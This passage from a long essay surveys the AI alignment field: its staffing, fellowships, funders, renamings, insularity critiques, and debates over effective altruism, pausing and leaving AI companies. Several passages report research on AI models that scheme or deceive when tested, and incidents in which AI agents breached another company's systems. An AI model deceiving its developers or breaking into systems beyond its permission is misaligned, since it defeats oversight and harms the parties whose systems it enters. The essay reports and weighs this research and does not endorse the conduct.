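Both teams lowered their stated ambition, and the reasons they gave were mostly about results. Biologists adopted the word "healthspan" partly to reassure funders and the public, but no funder was alarmed by the idea of fully explaining a neural network. The evidence that results drove the change is stronger for Google DeepMind, whose researchers published a comparison in which their own favoured tool lost. At Anthropic, the 18-month limit suggests that a judgement about how much time the team had also played a part. A team that expected to have thirty years might have met the same difficulties and carried on.

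### A different idea of success

The field's largest goal has changed in the same direction. MIRI wanted to solve alignment before anyone built a dangerous system. Marks describes a plan in which developers make each generation of AI safe enough to help with the next, so nobody needs a complete solution in advance.

Some researchers think this is working well enough that the older, more speculative research is unnecessary. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in doing more of it. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress in alignment.

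*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they comply with a written specification of their behaviour, but that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. A company can test compliance before each release, but those tests cannot show whether the specification asks for the right things, which was the part of the problem that worried Wiener.

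## Who works on alignment, who pays and who trusts it

Experiments on large language models take more people, money and computing power than theoretical work did, so alignment researchers had to look beyond the movements that started their field. Most of the new support has come from AI companies, and some from governments and universities. But much of the charitable money, and many of the people who decide how to spend it, still come from effective altruist circles.

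### Counting heads

The best public headcount is *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, by Stephen McAleese. He listed organisations that work on AI safety and estimated the full-time staff at each, for a total of about 1,100 people, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. In 2022 he had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. Part of the increase comes from better counting, because the newer data include more than 100 technical researchers for 2016, while the older version had fewer than 50.

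Government offices in Britain, the United States and the EU account for about 135 of the people on McAleese's lists, and none of these offices existed in 2022. The lists contain mistakes (one organisation appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40), but they probably miss more people than they double-count. Readers pointed out that many university researchers work on the same problems without belonging to anything called an AI safety organisation.

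Company staff are the hardest to count. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimated that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to the website Mentat, the column's total is 373 people, or 3.4 percent of the workforce, with roughly 200 of them at OpenAI. McAleese lists only 25 people at OpenAI. The OpenAI figures differ mostly because "safety" can cover anything from alignment experiments to dealing with abusive users.

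### How people get in

Many newcomers now enter technical research through a fellowship. The best known is MATS, which pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors. Longterm Wiki reports 461 applicants for summer 2023. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 for summer 2026, of whom 126 (5.7 percent) received offers. The number of applicants therefore grew nearly fivefold in three years, which is consistent with the 70 percent annual growth that one of the programme's leaders described in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (Kidd, 2025). These counts do not support Transformer's much higher figure of roughly 20-fold growth in three years.

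MATS has also made its selection less personal. In 2026 it reviewed applications centrally for the first time, using language models to screen and score them. For the largest track, experimental research, research skills made up 50 percent of the score, technical ability 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent. Applicants described their motivation, but sharing the movement's beliefs was not a separate part of the score. Mentors then ranked the candidates who passed this stage.

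By one estimate, technical fellowships of all kinds will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than three times the number of technical researchers McAleese counted a year earlier. Employers still complain of a shortage, mainly of experienced people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider interview, reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has 35 staff and offers up to $503,000 a year. A researcher no longer has to believe in the cause to take a job at that salary. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, says it can raise the money it needs but can't find enough people.

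Personal ties still matter in smaller groups. Alex Altair, who had been vetting applicants for a new research team, told Transformer it is "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knows. Shared values matter more in jobs that control money. A grantmaker interviewed in 2026 said foundations are usually better off hiring a young person who shares their aims than an experienced outsider. A newcomer can therefore enter alignment research through open competition and still depend on grants awarded by members of the movement.

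### What surveys can show about ties to the movement

There seems to be no representative survey of how many alignment researchers consider themselves effective altruists or rationalists. The best-known survey of the field comes from AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 3 May 2024) reports the results. About 125 alignment researchers took part. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong, the rationalists' own forum, and promised $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible response. Because participants were recruited and rewarded this way, the survey can't estimate how many researchers have no connection with effective altruism or rationalism.

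The survey's other results are still useful. The respondents were mostly under 30, 84 percent were men, and only about 40 percent had been involved for two years or more. Most disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance AI's capabilities, but they predicted that their colleagues would see alignment and advancing capabilities as incompatible goals. If the sample is typical, researchers thought their field was more cautious about speeding up AI than it was. This is relevant to Richard Ngo's complaint that researchers rarely challenged one another's excuses.

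Conference papers offer indirect evidence about people LessWrong doesn't reach. One project used a language model to identify the safety papers accepted at the three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, then searched them for links to safety organisations, training programmes and charitable funders. Five of the nine safety papers had such a link in 2019, compared with 150 of 954 (16 percent) in 2026. The search missed some links, and the model judged papers only by their titles and abstracts, so a paper about tricking chatbots could count as safety research even if the people who wrote it had never thought about superintelligence. Even so, most of the recent growth in safety papers at these conferences has come from people outside the field's own institutions.

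### Charities, governments and companies

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest charitable funder. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Coefficient Giving had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI, or a little over $100 million a year. It appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the conference papers, while the next largest charitable funder appears in ten. Some grants have since become very large. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's AI agents breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

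Governments started funding the field later. In 2023, Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, an unusually generous sum for a government. The American institute began with about $10 million. The US National Science Foundation also opened a $20 million programme on the safety of learning systems in 2023, but Open Philanthropy supplied part of the money. Government support outside Britain still looks too small to sustain the field if the movement's donors withdrew.

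Companies don't publish what they spend on alignment, so any figure is a guess. If the 373 people in the Bloomberg tally cost $500,000 each a year, close to the top of METR's pay range, their employers spend about $187 million a year on them before paying for any computing, which is more than Coefficient Giving's average. This funding also depends on company priorities. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on aligning superintelligent systems. It broke up the team within a year, and Jan Leike, one of its leaders, said on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

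Charitable and company money are also becoming harder to tell apart. In November 2026 Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and that the company plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees may become donors too, though they can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Nobody knows how much will go to alignment, because charities for global health and animal welfare also hope to receive some of the money.

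Alignment researchers would then depend on the fortunes of the companies they are supposed to check. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years. He suspects that established donors such as Moskovitz also have a lot of money in AI. A crash could therefore cut grants from old and new donors at once, although one commenter thought safety funding would then be less urgent.

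### The collapse of FTX

The field has already lost a major donor abruptly. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a prominent effective altruist. His Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes by September. On 10 November the fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

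Some groups never received money they had planned on, and the bankruptcy estate demanded that others return what they had received. The Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, decided to give back $1.25 million. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for help, but also paused most new grants for work on the long-term future while it reconsidered its standards. The collapse left the field more dependent on a single foundation.

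FTX's collapse didn't stop the field growing. McAleese's total nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, and a 2024 study of AI safety's culture by Ahmed and colleagues, which describes the fund's rise and fall, found the community "still going strong". The scandal cost effective altruism much of its good name, but its effect on the field is hard to isolate because ChatGPT came out 19 days after the bankruptcy, and the movement's warnings about AI began to reach a mass audience that same month.

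Bankman-Fried's FTX bought a stake in Anthropic for $500 million. Its bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors.

People dropped the "effective altruism" label faster than the ideas, as happened with eugenics. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in a 2025 interview that she didn't identify with the term and thought it outdated. Yet Pollard recounts that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, traces his friendship with Dario Amodei to a car journey they spent discussing which charities could do the most good.

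### Four changes of name

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change separated the institute from AI ethics more than from alignment. Five months later it launched an alignment research fund with £15 million from several backers.

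The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, so he was mostly rejecting the previous administration's policies. Some of President Trump's advisers had also attacked effective altruists' influence on those policies, and distance from the movement may have been part of the change's appeal. It was less clear whether the centre had broken with people from the movement, since Transformer still described Christiano as its head of safety in late 2025.

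Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving for a different reason. It had begun as a partnership serving Moskovitz and Tuna, and it wanted to attract and advise other donors. The word "coefficient" refers to its hope of multiplying the effect of their money. The old name had never mentioned effective altruism, and the foundation went on funding much the same causes, though its leaders may have been glad to distance it from some of its history while seeking new donors.

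MATS once stood for "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" and now stands for "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security". The programme started within the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Replacing "theory" with "security" suits both the field's newer agenda and the vocabulary governments prefer. In the 2026 round, 76 percent of applicants chose the experimental track and 31 percent chose theory, with some choosing both.

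These names mainly track changes in politics, donors and research topics. None of them is good evidence that an organisation has left the movement.

### Two studies of a close community

Ahmed and colleagues examined four activities that hold the AI safety community together: web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that members' moral convictions and claims to knowledge develop together, so outsiders need to understand the culture to judge the claims. The warning is reasonable, but it applies to any mission-driven discipline. A conservation biologist who loves forests can still count owls accurately, and a belief may be true even if it spread through a close community.

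In *Mind the Gap!*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on either subject among 102,329 from 12 conferences. They classed authors as "pure" if all their keywords came from one subject and "mixed" otherwise. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of co-author ties stayed within safety or within ethics. If pure authors had chosen one another at random, the share would have been about half.

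That headline figure seems to leave out the mixed authors, who make up 51 percent of the network. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' ties and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' ties stay within their own group. For every tie between the two groups, those rates imply about 2.8 ties within safety and 2.1 within ethics. That puts 4.9 of every 5.9 ties, or 83 percent, within a group, but only if ties to anyone else are not counted. Specialists in safety and ethics are divided, but about half the authors work somewhere between the two fields, at least by a keyword test that is fairly easy to pass.

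Most of the concentration in the links between the two groups comes from the general shape of the network. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest routes from safety to ethics, and the figure was still 53 percent when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. The study also measures alignment researchers' distance from ethicists, and they could cut every tie to effective altruism and still have no ethicists among their co-authors.

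### Insularity, and a warning from chimpanzees

In an article on insularity for Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, Celia Ford quotes outsiders' complaints. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said most academics thought alignment "very fringe" until recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the academic literature and reinvent its methods. To join the Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, an author has to win the trust of existing members, and working in the field professionally is not enough.

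Ford also reports a former OpenAI researcher's claim that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Researchers who leave the movement's institutions for a company may only exchange the movement's bias for the company's.

The sharpest scientific criticism concerns research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. In "Lessons from a Chimp" (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In the best-known failure, the psychologist Herbert Terrace thought a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky was forming sentences in sign language, until he studied the videotapes and found that Nim was mostly imitating and responding to his teachers' signs.

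Summerfield and colleagues think researchers who study AI scheming risk the same errors. These researchers may read human motives into a model's behaviour, rely on striking anecdotes, and lack a theory of what counts as scheming. In some tests, for example, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and then recorded deception when it did so. Summerfield and colleagues also point out that much of the work comes from a "small set of overlapping authors" who already expected dangerous AI. They take the risk of scheming seriously and want stricter experiments.

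The comparison is fair about motives and anecdotes, but less so about methods. Researchers can run a model thousands of times and change one sentence of the instructions, which nobody could do with Nim. Apollo Research, which ran one such test in 2024, found some deception even without the instruction to succeed at all costs, though less often. Outsiders need access to the model and the exact instructions to repeat those checks, and companies control much of that access. The Hugging Face breach shows that AI agents can do harm outside artificial stories, but does not by itself show that a system had a hidden plan.

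### The field's replies

Alignment researchers defend publishing informally mainly because it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Other machine learning researchers also post papers online before review, and reviewers in the field are often overworked and sometimes hand the job to a chatbot. Speed is a reason to post a result on a forum first, but it doesn't explain why the result is never formally published afterwards. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, they gave weaker reasons: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

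Some audiences already trust the field a good deal. Government agencies, companies and religious groups have asked METR for help understanding AI, according to 金融界. Public opinion is harder to judge. Transformer cites a Pew survey in which most Americans trusted scientists to act in the public interest, but that trust may not extend to alignment researchers who work outside scientific institutions.

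The field's record at mainstream conferences is the best answer to the charge that it is insular. In 2019, safety papers made up 0.3 percent of papers accepted at the three leading machine learning conferences. In 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come, the share was 8.3 percent, or 999 papers. Reviewers, most of whom have no stake in the movement, found this work good enough to publish.

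The conferences have accepted far more papers on some topics than on others. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted since 2019, 657 are about interpretability and 457 are about methods for training aligned models. Only 34 are about scheming and deception, and nine are about "control", the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is scheming. Researchers may have submitted few papers on these last two topics, so the low numbers don't show that reviewers dislike them. But the numbers are also little evidence that reviewers trust the research on scheming that critics find least convincing.

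## The dispute over whether alignment should separate further

Most safety papers at the leading machine learning conferences now come from outside the alignment field's own institutions. But much of the charitable money for alignment still comes from effective altruists, and people disagree about whether to loosen that tie as well. Some effective altruists argued for separation because they feared for their own movement. By late 2026 the dispute had shifted to whether people who think AI might kill everyone should work for AI companies.

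### Two movements instead of one

In 2023 the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, suggested that AI safety was big enough to have its own movement. Campaigns for global health and animal welfare had existed independently of effective altruism, whereas AI safety mostly grew up inside it. MacAskill feared that AI safety would end up "eating" effective altruism, which he wanted to remain a movement about how to do the most good and open to several answers.

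Another reason he gave, which matters more to alignment researchers, was that he had felt social pressure to hold certain beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. In his view, a group trying to change the world has trouble working out what is true. A member who expects the world to end soon sees someone who disagrees as at best useless and at worst harmful.

Separation might not relieve that pressure. At effective altruist conferences, AI researchers at least meet people who would rather fund malaria nets, and one forum user worried that separate events would end those conversations. Another suggested that AI safety doesn't need to be a movement, since most people in global health work without one.

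Tom Barnes, in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, drew the two groups as overlapping circles and tentatively proposed that they grow in different directions, AI safety among AI researchers and effective altruism into other causes. Effective altruists would eventually be one of many groups supporting AI safety, as they already are in global health. A commenter compared the movement to a university, which still matters after its students graduate.

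The comparison with global health also shows how far alignment is from being independent of effective altruism. According to another commenter, effective altruists spent about $400 million on global health and development in 2021, when the world spent nearly $70 billion on development assistance for health. Their share was about 0.6 percent, so most health workers would not notice if they left, whereas alignment researchers would notice at once because a foundation with roots in effective altruism is by far their largest charitable funder.

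The most practical argument for separation is recruitment. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, an organiser who had worked with student groups at Stanford, MIT and Harvard compared AI safety groups with effective altruist ones. With similar publicity at MIT, the AI safety programmes drew about five times as many applications. About two dozen winners of international science competitions and experienced student researchers joined the AI safety programmes, but very few joined the effective altruist ones. Professors and graduate students were also more interested in a technical subject than in a general philosophy of doing good.

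Those figures measure initial interest, and ChatGPT had recently made AI a popular subject. The organiser conceded that effective altruist groups had a longer record and that the AI groups had put less emphasis on careful reasoning. More seriously, readers said that some students who came to work on safety ended up making AI more capable because they couldn't find safety jobs. One participant guessed that the groups contributed about 20 times as much to safety research as to capabilities research. Another thought capabilities research got a much larger share than that, but nobody had data.

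### Distance from the movement's values

MacAskill and Barnes wanted a friendly separation, but Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, wants distance from effective altruism because she rejects its values. A month after FTX collapsed, she wrote in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022) that the movement was driving AI's research agenda and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems". If she is right, a new name and separate conferences would achieve little, because the same donors could keep funding the same questions.

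Richard Ngo shares the movement's fears but supports her charge about the race, arguing that alignment researchers did more for capabilities than for alignment. The fears themselves are harder to dismiss as products of effective altruism. The journalist Garrison Lovely offers Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, as a counterexample. Bengio spent years on AI ethics and AI's immediate harms, also worries about human extinction, and calls the choice between the two subjects a false one.

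Bengio is not alone. The rationalist writer Scott Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get more priority. The survey appears in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), which answers a different accusation, that companies exaggerate the danger to promote their products or shut out competitors.

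The survey is good evidence that companies did not invent the worry, but it doesn't show that they act on it. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, complains that the companies' leaders signed a warning about extinction in 2023 and then sped up. Other critics doubt the warnings even when something has gone wrong. After AI models broke into outside systems during security tests, Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, noted that people could see either models slipping out of control or a company with careless network security. Both readings may be partly right, and carelessness is itself a concern if the models are dangerous.

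### Accepting the conclusion without the reasoning

Some effective altruists fear that separation will weaken the field's purpose. Recruits who have learned that "AI safety" is important, but haven't thought about why extinction would be so bad, may not be able to tell which AI projects bear on it and may be equally happy to work on copyright or faulty driverless cars. One effective altruist reported meeting several people who had completed a well-known introductory course on AI safety and seemed unaware that extinction was a concern.

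Organisations could lose their purpose in the same way, through steps that each look sensible. One might gather influence to use against the largest risks later, but never decide that the time has come. Another might hire experts for their connections, which changes its culture slightly and prompts a few of the most committed staff to leave, making the next change easier. People also tend to want what their colleagues respect. In Washington that might be beating China, and in an AI company it might be building a better product.

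The argument assumes that people who know the movement's philosophy resist such pressures, which is doubtful because people who knew it as well as anyone have moved closer to the companies. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, argues that effective altruist institutions have drawn people towards the companies. Coefficient Giving once made a very large grant that secured a seat on OpenAI's board, it has never directly funded campaigns for a pause, and its chief executive left for Anthropic. Douglas has also heard of people applying to safety fellowships mainly as a fast route into a company. Some of this evidence is impression and hearsay, but the grant and the chief executive's move are not.

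Another objection is that a separate profession of safety researchers would lose touch with the people who build AI. Critics of separation point to computer security, where programmers often build something dangerous and leave specialists to patch the most obvious holes afterwards. This is a good argument against separating safety from machine learning, but it has little bearing on whether safety should separate from effective altruism. Engineers might even adopt safety methods more readily if they stopped thinking of them as an odd idea from a small movement. As Transformer observes, AI companies increasingly do the safety research themselves. Isolation from engineers is therefore not the main danger today, and researchers may instead be too close to the builders to criticise them freely.

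### Racing carefully or not racing

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued that the AI safety community had split into two camps. One camp thinks somebody will inevitably build superintelligence, so their own company or country should build it first and do so safely. The other thinks nobody should race towards it. He says the first camp usually prefers voluntary commitments, while the second wants binding standards like those a company has to meet before it can sell a medicine.

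Leaders of both camps had signed the 2023 warning about extinction, but the institute's 2025 statement, which sought a moratorium on superintelligence, divided them. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that more than 50,000 people signed it. Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign, but none did. An employee of one company told him they would have signed if they hadn't feared for their career.

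Effective altruism is also split. One disillusioned member concluded that most of the movement's money and influence was in the racing camp. But in a poll of 39 users of its forum, 60 percent wanted advanced AI never to be built or wanted a pause, either immediately or after some triggering event. Both can be true, since no large donors took part in the poll.

In 2026 many company employees took a position between the two camps. On 28 July more than 1,200 of them published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The programmer Simon Willison gives a later count of 1,324 signers, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague. The commentator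 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signers wanted to prepare for a slowdown and were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race, but it falls behind if it slows down alone and gets ahead if it races while the others wait. Each therefore keeps racing unless it can trust and check the others, which is why the signers wanted tools for checking before promises to slow down.

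### Whether to leave the companies

In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a statement in which he wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Other researchers had left with similar warnings. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed.

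Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before, but was staying in the field by moving to METR, the non-profit that tests AI models. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that many former colleagues are terrified by the risks of what they are building, but expect less conscientious people to replace them if they stop. He doubts that governments will be willing to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see how fast it is advancing. He wants companies to report near-misses as well as accidents, and to let independent assessors check their safety plans.

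Bengio (2026) went further in an open letter published on 8 October, telling researchers who truly put safety first that it was time to leave the companies building the most advanced AI. He conceded that employees have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thinks that safety teams are not slowing the race enough and that their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also admitted to years of motivated reasoning about his own research. He offered his non-profit, LawZero, as one place researchers could work instead. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, a large sum in a field that has relied on private donors, though it goes to one organisation.

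Scott Alexander opposes what he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". He supports campaigning for a global pause, but wants a fallback in case it fails. In that fallback, companies that take alignment seriously build as large a lead as they can. Just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, they pause together, use their lead to make one system safe, and release it before less careful rivals catch up. If safety-minded people resign now, those companies may not have a lead when they need to pause.

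Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is in practice the same as the plan of people who simply want their own side to win. He had long admired Alexander for asking people to follow rules that would still work if their opponents followed them too. A rule that the good side should race fails this test, because every side thinks it is the good one. The objection is strong against racing, but it leaves open what a careful company should do if its rivals refuse to stop.

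In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), who helped build DeepMind's first chatbots, proposes that a company stop its capabilities work for a limited time and move the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If no rival follows, the company resumes training. It risks only part of its lead, and it can define the pause to suit its own teams. Alexander favours promises to pause if others do. Irving thinks such promises are no easier to obtain, because each company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what the others were doing.

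Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, holds that resigning while raising the alarm obviously works. Coxon's case supports this only in part, because his warning gained weight from colleagues who had stayed. The job a person leaves also matters. A company loses some of its ability to build stronger models when a pretraining researcher resigns, but when a safety researcher resigns, it loses someone who might have found or reported a fault. Bengio's appeal is therefore more persuasive for Coxon's kind of work than for Benton's, unless the safety researcher can do similar work from outside.

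### The search for ordinary supporters

Other campaigners think neither resignations nor expert advice will succeed without support from voters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, argues that a community used to private meetings with officials has left the public argument to industry lobbyists and populists. A March protest outside Anthropic's office drew at most a couple of hundred people. In a 2025 poll, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Campaigners could join people who fear for their jobs, children or privacy, and treat the loss of human control as a larger version of the same complaint about unaccountable companies.

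Anton Leicht disagrees in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*. He does not mind ordinary people joining the debate, but he opposes a planned effort to create a popular movement. He observes that some supporters of the idea believe the public already cares about AI safety, some that it needs to learn to, and others only that private persuasion has failed. Transformer reports that he thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could ruin both. A coalition built around data centres and child safety might also win laws on those subjects and drop the issue of extinction.

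Leicht's fear is reasonable and resembles the effective altruists' fear about new recruits. But extinction is already at the bottom of the public's list of concerns, so campaigners have less to lose from a coalition than he suggests. The danger to credibility is easier to show. The Center for AI Safety parted with its new head of public engagement after about two weeks, when recordings emerged of him saying that the right response to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language.

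Researchers also disagree about whether they should campaign themselves. In the 2025 discussion *safety researchers should take a public stance*, one participant publicly backed a global ban or pause, while another doubted that researchers' silence was the main obstacle to such a measure. Experiments involving climate scientists suggest that advocacy does little harm to their credibility unless the policy they advocate is unpopular. A halt to AI may be less popular than safety testing. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with alignment researchers.

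Some founders of alignment research have already appealed to the public. In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign against superintelligence, planned for cinemas and outdoor sites in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) complained that the campaign's video never explains what superintelligence is or why it would lead to extinction. Another user thought the omission mattered less because many people already distrust AI companies. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an organiser from the campaign group PauseAI draws on experience in environmental policy to warn against letting an industry set the terms of debate.

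Support is also coming from scientists with no background in effective altruism. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports on an October letter that also asked for breaches by AI systems to be made public. Together with the company employees, the protesters and MIRI's new audience, these scientists look like the start of another movement. They agree that AI is advancing too fast for society to manage safely but disagree about whether to stop it, and few of them need to care about the distant future or which charities do the most good.

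So far this new movement has produced more political demands than research. It has not replaced effective altruism as a source of grants or given alignment researchers a new set of questions, and some of its leaders came from effective altruism. Researchers are separating from effective altruism faster in name and recruitment than in funding, while a broader cause forms around them. They could come to depend on that cause's approval, much as they once depended on effective altruists' donations.

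### Rules for trusting a claim

Outsiders might trust alignment research more if they could check its claims without first deciding whether to trust its practitioners. In July 2026, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a code for this purpose in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Navaie argues that alignment claims are hard to support because researchers often have to show that a system will not do something, even when an attacker tries to make it. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, so they can report its average score. In alignment, an average can hide the failures that matter, since a system that behaves well 99.9 percent of the time still misbehaves in the other 0.1 percent.

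The code has eight principles. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, publish failures, and disclose their funding and conflicts of interest. They would also commission at least one independent team to try to break each major safety claim. The code allows exceptions for material too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. Researchers would have to list anything they withhold, give the reason, explain how a reviewer could get access, and say when the decision will be reconsidered. Reviewers would score each principle 0 for absent, 1 for partial or 2 for met. A good score would mean that outsiders can check the work, but not that any AI system is safe.

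Navaie's early results suggest that the rule on independent checks would change the field most. In a pilot of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an outside replication, audit or attempt to break its main claim. The sample is small, and even if a quarter of all alignment papers had such a check, a random ten would include none about 6 percent of the time. Navaie also coded the papers alone, and a larger study with a second coder is under way. In a separate trial of the scoring system on eight papers, agreement between scorers reached 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

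Under the code, an effective altruist, a company employee and a critic such as Gebru would all have to meet the same standard of evidence. That would help with disputes over results, but it would not address Gebru's complaint about who sets the agenda, because a researcher could follow all eight principles while studying only the questions a donor likes. Independent teams would also need access to the companies' models.

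Adopting the code also poses a problem similar to the one the companies face over slowing down. A researcher who follows it when rivals do not will publish later and reveal more faults than they do. Navaie therefore designed the scoring system so that journals, conferences, funders and laboratories could apply it to everyone at once. The AI companies are among those with the most power to insist on it, but it would expose their own safety claims to criticism.
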